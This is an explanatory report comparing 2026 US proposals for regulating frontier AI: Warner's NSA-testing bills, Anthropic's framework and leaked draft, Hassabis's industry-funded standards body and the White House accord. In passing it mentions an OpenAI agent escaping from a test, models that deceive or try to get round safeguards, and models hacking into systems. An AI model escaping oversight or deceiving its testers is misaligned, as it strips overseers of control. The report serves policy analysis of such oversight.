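Members could not vote on a matter that would "directly and materially" benefit them or their employer. This would stop an OpenAI employee from voting on a decision about an OpenAI model, but it might not stop them from voting for an expensive security practice that OpenAI already followed and its smaller rivals could not afford.

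A biased vote would do limited harm because the board would write only best practices, which developers could ignore. It would recommend how developers should document their models, protect them from hackers, assess the risk from their own staff and pay for safety research.

The bill itself contains the binding duties. At least 21 days before releasing a frontier model, a company would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to it, including the weights and the software needed to run it, so that testers could remove its safeguards. Three weeks is enough to run existing tests. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range in four days, although the range had taken five months to build.

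The NSA could not delay a release and could only send the developer voluntary guidance. Companies that run power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure could also try the model against their own systems in a secure test-bed before its public release. This may be the most valuable part of the bill, because defenders would have a few weeks to find and fix weaknesses without anyone having to decide whether the model was safe.

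If a spy agency holds the weights of every frontier model, those weights could leak. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA, and criminals and foreign governments used them in some of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. The bill requires "access" to the weights, so a developer might be able to comply by providing a secure machine on its own premises instead of sending a copy. The bill should specify whether this is allowed, since the current text leaves it unclear.

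The bill covers any model that performs, or that someone could modify to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. It would therefore cover dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which the FRONTIER Act would miss. But a developer would have to judge for itself whether its model qualified. The board's tests would help, but the bill does not make their results binding. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would therefore probably decide what "high levels of performance" means, unless Congress expressly let the board define it.

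Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. NIST would report a violation to the Attorney General, who would have to warn the company and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A company could release a model on June 1 without telling the NSA, sell it for five weeks, and pay no penalty if it got a warning on July 1 and complied on July 8.

A company that ignored the warning would be fined at least $100,000 for each day that the model was on sale without the NSA's guidance, even though the bill calls that guidance voluntary. Over a full year, the minimum would come to $36.5 million, which would not worry a large developer, though a court could impose more. Companies would also have to list their models in a public registry before release, but the bill sets no specific fine for failing to do so. Reporting of safety incidents would be voluntary.

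### A board with enforceable standards

In September 2026 Warner and two other Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, proposed a stronger bill. Under the bill, a board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards, and developers would have to give access 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it.

Enforceability would change the board's role. If the board in Warner's July proposal advised developers to keep model weights on specially protected hardware, a developer could decline and risk only criticism, whereas declining to follow the same standard under the September bill would break the law.

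The longer access period would give testers time to investigate a surprising result, but it would also delay releases more. A company that released a new model every four months and submitted only finished models would wait 45 days in each cycle, more than a third of the time. The real delay would probably be shorter, since the company could run its own final tests during that period.

A board that makes rules also raises a constitutional question that an advisory board does not. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States. The President must appoint senior officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress can let the President alone, a court or the head of a department appoint junior officers. The directors of NIST, the NSA and CISA do not head departments, so Warner's July method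 of choosing members would not work for a board that could bind companies. Congress would also have to consider whether developers' employees should vote on the rules for their own industry.

### Anthropic's June framework

Two leading developers published proposals in June 2026. OpenAI released its blueprint on June 2, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes one of the blueprint's main ideas as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal law. States would have done the experimenting, and companies would get one set of rules. Any gain in protection would depend on which state provisions Congress copied and whether states could still add to them.

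Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft. He wrote that developers should have to submit their models to technical testing and auditing, and that the release of a model that failed "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", according to Coin Insider. The comparison suggests a regulator like the FAA that certifies each model before release. Anthropic's detailed proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is more cautious.

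The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

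At least one independent evaluator would review each developer's unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models, and publish any disagreement with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in important cases. Random assignment would address a conflict of interest in the FRONTIER Act, which lets developers choose their assessors.

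Anthropic offered several options for blocking a dangerous model rather than committing itself to one. An agency could act against a company whose evaluation was missing, rushed or biased, or had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Congress could let the agency do this directly or require it to go to court.

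One suggested safeguard would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the government could not step in if a qualified evaluator made an honest mistake. An FAA limited in this way could ground an aircraft if Boeing's engineers had skipped a test or reported a danger, but not if its own staff had found a danger that Boeing's engineers had missed.

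### The October draft

On October 16 *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The company presented it as the framework in legislative language. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft was also weaker than the framework in several respects.

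| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, possibly licences and random assignment | Evaluators certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department |
| Blocking a model | By an agency or a court, with temporary measures in emergencies | By a court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Congress should override them only narrowly, and only with a rigorous federal regime | Overrides state frontier laws and stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
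| Later changes | An agency reviews who is covered every year and may update guidance | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures. Tom's Hardware reported that a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not affect the evaluator's independence. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock, who admired the FRONTIER Act, predicting that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

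The court procedure drew even more criticism. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

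That omission probably matters less than it seems to, because a judge who had found an imminent catastrophic risk would already have the harm in mind, but it could still decide a close case. Refusing all deference seems the bigger mistake, because under Anthropic's draft a judge with no technical staff would have to decide whether the government was right about, say, a model's ability to attack a power grid. Under the FRONTIER Act, the judge instead asks whether the government reasoned properly from the evidence.

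Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the general approach and compared the procedure with how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. He argued that the power to halt a model is large enough to need a safeguard against abuse, but that the standard for using it should not be so strict that the government never does. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and criticises his reply.

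The workplace law is a better precedent than Anthropic's critics acknowledge. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary can ask a federal court to stop work that threatens imminent death or serious injury. The judge can issue a temporary order within hours, before hearing from the employer, though it lasts at most five days. Requiring a regulator to go to court therefore need not cause a long delay.

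Mowshowitz replies that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while a frontier model could cause irreversible harm. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue in court afterwards. He also points out that the evaluator, whom the developer picks, may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. This is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on courts, because the evidence a judge needs may never be collected.

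Anthropic's draft omits the best version of its idea, a compromise suggested in the framework. The agency could act at once in an emergency, but its order would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. With a period of about ten days, this would be as fast as the FRONTIER Act's provisional order, and a developer would not have to wait up to 45 days for a judge.

The draft is also strange for Anthropic, which had lost two models to export controls in June. Cimino said the new procedure would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If so, the Commerce Secretary could avoid the court by sending another letter like the one of June 12. The FRONTIER Act would protect Anthropic better here because it limits the use of other laws. Hashim claimed that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. That seems right about state governments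 and courts but, given Cimino's answer, not about the federal government.

Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthropic soon said it would revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and said that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

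In November, Amodei (2026) went much further than the draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of progress. The evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. Amodei added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can build on, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

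On December 7 Amodei said that he had not read the October draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that Anthropic's position had not changed. The essay and the draft propose different approaches, so legislators who want to know what the company supports would need to ask for a new text.

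### Who should decide what is safe

Cruz would rather have judges than a new agency decide whether a developer has acted responsibly. Senators have also discussed a duty of care, which would require developers to take reasonable precautions and leave courts to decide what was reasonable. Such a duty can adapt to new technology without new rules. But courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt, so it is a poor way to prevent a catastrophe. It could also take years of cases before developers know what they must do.

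In September a coalition of twenty advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Of the four proposals, Warner's September bill comes closest to these demands. Anthropic's draft is furthest from them, because it would give nobody in government the power to set a standard for a safe model.

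The case against a new agency predates all of these bills. In 2023 the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made it in two parts in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. R Street first argues that Congress should create an agency only where it needs expertise that no existing body has. AI specialists share some technical knowledge, but judging the risks of AI in policing requires different expertise from judging them in music. An agency for all AI would end up regulating the whole economy as a "shadow legislator".

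This argument, like Sharma and Rozenshtein's doubts about a single AI agency, is weaker against an office that only tests models. Testing whether models can help people with weapons or cyberattacks takes specialised skill, and the agencies for transport, drugs and consumer products that R Street would rely on have little of it.

R Street's second argument is that a regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. It thinks the risk is greatest when a regulator makes rules for a single industry, because the agency and the established firms both dislike disruption. Large developers could help write rules that their smaller rivals could not afford to follow. This might start with a board like Warner's July one, whose members include developers' employees.

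Regulatory capture is a danger with or without an agency. Self-certified evaluators whom developers choose and pay would have at least as much reason to please developers as an agency would. Revenue and spending thresholds can spare small firms the most expensive duties. Congress could also let only people with no stake in a developer vote on binding standards, and allow companies to give evidence like everyone else.

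R Street also warns that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily, so an official sign-off could be out of date before it arrived. This is a persuasive objection to reviewing every update, but a much weaker one to testing a major new model for 21 or 45 days.

One bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, putting the emergency power in a department that deals mainly with security rather than trade. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out principles for legislation. In November, with only weeks of the term left, members of the House were still making their own plans.

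### Would compulsory approval violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. Critics argue that requiring permission to release an AI model is prior restraint. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* quotes Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, who called an earlier licensing proposal from the Center for AI Policy "abjectly unconstitutional". R Street similarly argues that if code is speech, algorithms are speech too.

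The objection has some support in the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final ruling.

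Bernstein wrote his code, and other programmers could read it to learn his ideas. A model's weights are billions of numbers that training produces and nobody writes, and a person learns almost nothing from reading them. This supports Mark and Scher's view that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights. A model's answers look much more like speech, but it is less clear whose speech they are.

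Even if a model counts as speech, the government can often regulate what software does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. A test of whether a model can break into a network is easy to defend on the same basis, but testing whether it can change people's political opinions would be much harder to defend, because the government would be judging the content of what the model wrote.

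In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court also set procedural requirements for state boards whose approval films needed before cinemas could show them. The Court held that such a board must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the board must itself go to court and prove its case there, and the court must rule promptly.

If judges applied the *Freedman* conditions to AI, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would be vulnerable because its tests have no time limit. Warner's July bill has a fixed limit of 21 days, after which the developer can release the model regardless of the NSA's opinion. Anthropic's draft fits the conditions best, since the government would have to sue and prove its case. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be easier to challenge because a developer might wait weeks for a judge.

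No American court has ruled on compulsory approval for AI models, so it is too early for either side to be confident. The objection would probably succeed against a law that let officials refuse a licence on vague grounds and take as long as they liked, but probably not against one with narrow tests for weapons and cyber abilities, firm deadlines and quick access to a judge. Companies that publish their models' weights would have a better claim than those that sell access, because publishing a file looks more like publishing a book.

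### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an AI commission

Congress had long created commissions whose members the President could dismiss only for cause. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over policy differences.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the FTC, including Rebecca Slaughter, without claiming that either had done anything wrong. Slaughter sued and lost when the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that the Constitution gives executive power to the President, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. The Court treated the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, differently. In a 2025 order it had already described the Fed as "a uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots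 in the country's first national banks, a history that a new AI commission would not share.

Congress could still create an AI commission with five members, staggered terms and a limit on how many could belong to one party. But a President could dismiss the members from the other party and leave their seats empty, as happened at the FTC. A commissioner who wanted to restrict a politically favoured company's model, or to leave a disfavoured company's model alone, would know that the President could dismiss them at any time.

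The ruling therefore weakens one of the main arguments for a commission over an office led by one person, though several members may still make better decisions than one. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a purely advisory board from dismissal, because such a board does not exercise executive power, but the President could ignore its advice.

Congress has other ways to limit political control. It can require an agency to publish its test results, give written reasons for its decisions, meet deadlines and treat models with similar abilities alike. These duties bind whoever runs the agency, and a court can enforce them. Private assessors can also put their findings on record before any official can change them.

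*Trump v. Slaughter* makes judges more attractive as decision-makers, because federal judges serve for life and the President cannot dismiss them. But a judge can rule only on cases that someone brings. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Secretary, whom the President can dismiss at any time, would decide whether to ask for an order. The judge could protect a developer from an unjustified ban, but could not act against a dangerous model if the Secretary chose to leave it alone.

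## An industry-funded standards body and the White House accord: supervised and voluntary self-regulation

American stockbrokers answer mainly to a private organisation that they fund, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and the White House considered one too. In September the White House settled for a much weaker two-page accord, in which six companies promised to control and audit their own models.

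### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It has about 4,000 staff and oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. It spends well over $1 billion a year, more than 100 times what Congress gave CAISI.

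FINRA's power rests on the legal requirement that firms trading securities for the public join it, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but it can demand records and testimony from its members and bar anyone who refuses.

Congress authorised associations of this kind in 1938 and made joining profitable by letting members deny outsiders the discounts they gave each other. It did not make membership compulsory until 1983.

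FINRA needs the SEC's approval to make a rule. Once its board has agreed on a proposal, FINRA sends it to the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and a contested rule can take 240 days. The SEC can also add to, delete or rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

Discipline goes through several stages. Suppose FINRA's examiners find that a brokerage firm has been charging customers hidden fees. FINRA's enforcement staff bring a complaint before a hearing panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court of appeals.

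### The Alpine case

Alpine Securities, a small brokerage in Utah, is challenging this system in court. In 2022 a FINRA panel decided to expel Alpine for misusing customers' money, among other things, and ordered it to stop the practices at once. FINRA later accused Alpine of breaking that order thousands of times and tried to expel it through a faster procedure, under which the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it.

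Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution does not let a private body exercise so much government power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that Alpine would probably win on one narrow point, that FINRA could not expel a firm through the fast procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. One of the three judges wanted to stop the whole proceeding. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. FINRA keeps its powers with this one limit, and the broader challenge went back to the lower courts.

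In a second cautionary case, Congress gave a private authority the power to write safety rules for horse racing in 2020, but the Federal Trade Commission could only check that the rules fitted the statute. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this was unconstitutional because the Commission could not change the rules. Congress gave the Commission the power to change them about six weeks later.

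A FINRA for AI would need the same safeguards. A government agency would need the power to rewrite the private body's rules and to review any decision to keep a model off the market, probably before the decision took effect. Waiting for that review would be a problem in an emergency, when a model might do damage within hours. In that case, the private body could report the danger to the agency, which could order the model off the market itself.

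### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his proposal on July 14, 2026, about a month after the government forced Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos. He called that episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped to have a new body running before the end of the year.

Under the plan Hassabis set out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the new body would start by choosing a set of benchmarks, which it would update as AI improved. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Other models would be exempt. Defining frontier models by benchmark scores avoids the weakness of the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold.

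A developer would give the body a frontier model up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in the June executive order. Government agencies and the national laboratories would help test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. Other tests would check for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. After release, the developer would work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities.

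Sharing models would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a developer would have to pass them before deploying a frontier model in the United States. Hassabis thinks this requirement "could quickly follow". For brokers, 45 years passed between the law that authorised their association and the law that made them join. The requirement would presumably come faster for AI, but it would also need an act of Congress, and the proposal does not explain what happens if Congress fails to pass one.

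The second stage would also go well beyond FINRA's role. FINRA mainly polices the conduct of firms and individuals, and a broker does not need its permission for each new product. Hassabis's body would have the power of pre-market approval, which makes it closer to an industry-funded FDA. The proposal leaves the body to define what counts as passing, which is the hardest thing to write.

Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would also have seats. The industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would have to compete with AI companies for staff and pay for large amounts of computing. FINRA can likewise pay staff more than a federal agency can.

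The body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. This is the boldest part of the plan and carries the most legal risk, because competitors who agree to hold back a product can violate antitrust law. The SEC supervises brokers' associations under a statute, which gives them some protection, but a voluntary AI body would have no such statute.

Hassabis's own company would be one of the main members, but his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. AI company leaders disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Dario Amodei's call for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, and with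 Altman's for an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The plan at the White House

Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and Susie Wiles, the President's chief of staff, was studying it. The new regulator would report to the SEC. Both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised government orders would help set its standards.

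The report left unclear what the regulator would test, who would pay for it, and what the SEC would do. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, but it has no particular expertise in judging whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Its power over FINRA comes from a securities statute that does not cover AI models. An executive order could have set up a voluntary body but could not by itself have made membership compulsory as it is for brokers.

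The plan also had opponents. On the day of the report, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a cheaper model that rivalled American ones. David Sacks, who still advised the President on technology, criticised America for "tying itself in knots", partly through calls for government approval of models.

Officials later circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By the end of September the administration had chosen the accord instead.

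### Five objections and their remedies

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer, but that its success depends on details nobody had settled. It was written by Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer; Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at NIST; and Kat Duffy, who works on technology policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They raise five problems.

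| Problem | Why it matters | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies would fund their own judges | Keep industry money away from the people who define "safe" |
| National security | Test results could themselves be secrets, and spies would target the body | Set up a small cleared group and three levels of disclosure before the first secret finding |
| Legitimacy | Allies and the public may distrust an American industry body | Reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and protect money for studying effects on rights |
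| Access and talent | Developers choose what testers see, and employ most of the experts | Tie funding to guaranteed access, including to unreleased models, and build a separate career for evaluators |
| Measurement | Nobody has a settled science of testing frontier models | Certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and admit that early results are provisional |

Their main structural remedy is to separate three jobs that FINRA-style proposals tend to combine. One organisation would write the specifications for what counts as "safe" and "tested", and would take no money from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that produces AI benchmarks. Evaluators with a record of serving the public would run the tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, which has decades of experience with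 classified research, with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

For example, the first organisation might decide that a model must not help a novice through a particular step in making a pathogen. Companies would fund the secure computers that evaluators used to check this. RAND could then report a failure without risking the income of the people who wrote the standard.

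The separation is sensible, but it removes one of the main attractions of a FINRA for AI, which is that the industry pays for everything. Somebody else would have to fund the specifications every year. Congress is the obvious candidate, but it has so far given CAISI very little money. A foundation could also pay, though many of the richest donors interested in AI safety have ties to AI companies.

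Tying money to access is easier to defend, because a developer under a multi-year contract for both could not quietly withdraw either. In Hassabis's first stage, as with the British institute, a developer could withhold any model it chose.

The measurement problem affects Hassabis's plan most, because the body would test a single version of each model. Certifying the developer's processes avoids this problem, but a company can follow an excellent process and still release a dangerous model. A regulator probably needs both kinds of evidence, and should state how little confidence the early tests deserve.

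### Capture, and what happened to credit ratings

Companies usually capture regulators without bribery. They have the information a regulator needs, may offer its staff their next jobs, and care more about each decision than anyone else does. Suppose a safety rule would cost one developer $100 million and give each of 300 million people a benefit worth 50 cents. The public would gain $150 million in total, but 50 cents is too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist, so the regulator would hear mostly from the developer.

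FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this may not be enough, because public members' interests can shift over time. For example, a professor with no industry ties might join an AI body's board and later take a developer's money for a laboratory, while the board would still formally have a public majority.

A regulator that depends on fees can come under pressure to please the companies that pay them, as the FDA's critics complain. The pressure is greater when the companies can also choose who assesses them. Credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are the standard example, and Nguyen and colleagues call them the closest analogy to evaluators funded by the AI companies they assess.

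A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began charging bond issuers instead, partly because photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold securities backed by the payments. Holders of the safest slice were paid first, and other investors absorbed the early losses. The banks wanted the top rating, AAA, for as large a slice as possible.

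Suppose a bank wants to sell a bundle worth $500 million. Agency A would give the top rating only if other investors absorbed the first 20% of losses, so the bank could sell $400 million as AAA. Agency B requires only 15%, which allows $425 million. The bank hires B, and A earns little or nothing. A then has an obvious reason to relax its standard if it wants the next contract, and B has no reason to tighten its own, even if nobody at either agency lies.

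In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day, according to the commission Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA that year.

Besides payment by issuers, another cause was the agencies' models, which relied on years of rising house prices and underestimated how many borrowers would default together. An agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake, and big investors can also have reasons to dislike a downgrade. But the two problems made each other worse, because an agency that profits from an optimistic assumption has little reason to question it.

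AI evaluators would depend on a few very large clients, because there are only a few frontier developers. With the accord's six signatories divided equally among three audit firms, a firm would lose half of this work if one of its two clients left. Evaluators would also have plenty of room to choose lenient methods in good faith, because the science is less settled than credit analysis was.

In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, so that banks could not pick the most generous one. The final law only told the SEC to study the idea, and issuers still choose and pay most agencies. Anthropic's June framework revived the idea of assigning evaluators, this time for AI. The FRONTIER Act would license IVOs but let developers choose among them.

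### The accord of September 29

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

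- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

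The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text says that Congress or an agency might eventually turn the measures into law, but the accord creates no legal duty.

The accord's controls apply during training, which is an advantage. Hassabis's review would start at most 30 days before a release, too late to catch an agent that escapes from a test months earlier, as OpenAI's did. The accord's auditors would also examine a company's controls over time instead of certifying one version of a model, roughly as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

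The administration set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow this up. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the SEC and so knows the FINRA model well. Its charter, adopted on October 15, started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force asked the President's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models.

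On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The last commitment is softer, as the White House says that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post).

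Auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before any auditor had looked at a model. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist. That is acceptable if they help to spot gaps early, but auditors who help to write the standards and then judge them are no longer very independent.

### What FINRA has and the accord lacks

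| | FINRA | Hassabis's body | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers | Voluntary, later a condition of US deployment | Voluntary |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves them | The body writes the tests with help from federal agencies | Companies write their own, with no government approval |
| Access | Any relevant records or testimony | The model, up to 30 days before release | Whatever the company shows its auditor |
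| Sanctions | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Later, exclusion from the US market | None |
| Appeal | Within FINRA, then the SEC and a federal court | Left open | None, since there are no sanctions |

A company that loses interest in the accord can stop complying. Suppose an auditor concludes that a developer's safeguards don't adequately prevent its model from helping with bioweapons, and the board committee agrees, but the chief executive wants to release the model anyway. The developer would risk a resignation, a leak to the press and perhaps an angry call from the White House, whereas a brokerage in a comparable position would risk expulsion.

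The lack of an appeal procedure in the accord matters even if the accord itself gives developers nothing to appeal against. The government can still use export controls, as it did in June, and the accord gives developers no protection against them.

Internal checks have already failed at one signatory. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. An independent board committee might have heard the warnings if the staff who raised them could have reached it.

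### The case for leaving it to the companies

Basu (2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' record of self-policing. He argued that frontier models are so complex that outsiders struggle to examine them, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse them. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

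Trump is partly right about expertise. Developers know their models better than any government office, and they can change a safeguard faster than an agency can change a rule. The accord is also already in place, whereas there is no federal law on frontier AI, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described agreement in Congress as "elusive". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start" and said it would not be the only thing the companies ever did.

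But complexity is a reason to hire outside experts, like those at Britain's AI Security Institute. And catching criminals afterwards does not stop a model from escaping by itself, the danger that the accord's own text on hacking addresses. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, thinks only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers will reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' decisions.

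Self-regulation works best when companies fear stricter government control. Brokers accept FINRA partly because the SEC could regulate them directly. The June export controls gave AI companies a similar fear, and may explain why so many of their leaders backed Hassabis within days. A president who opposes new AI laws and trusts the companies to police themselves reduces that pressure.

### The auditors' own complaint

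Audit firms stand to earn money from the accord, and one has criticized it as vague. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it requires independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep this promise by giving experts full access, while another could keep it by having the firm that designed its controls check only a few of them.

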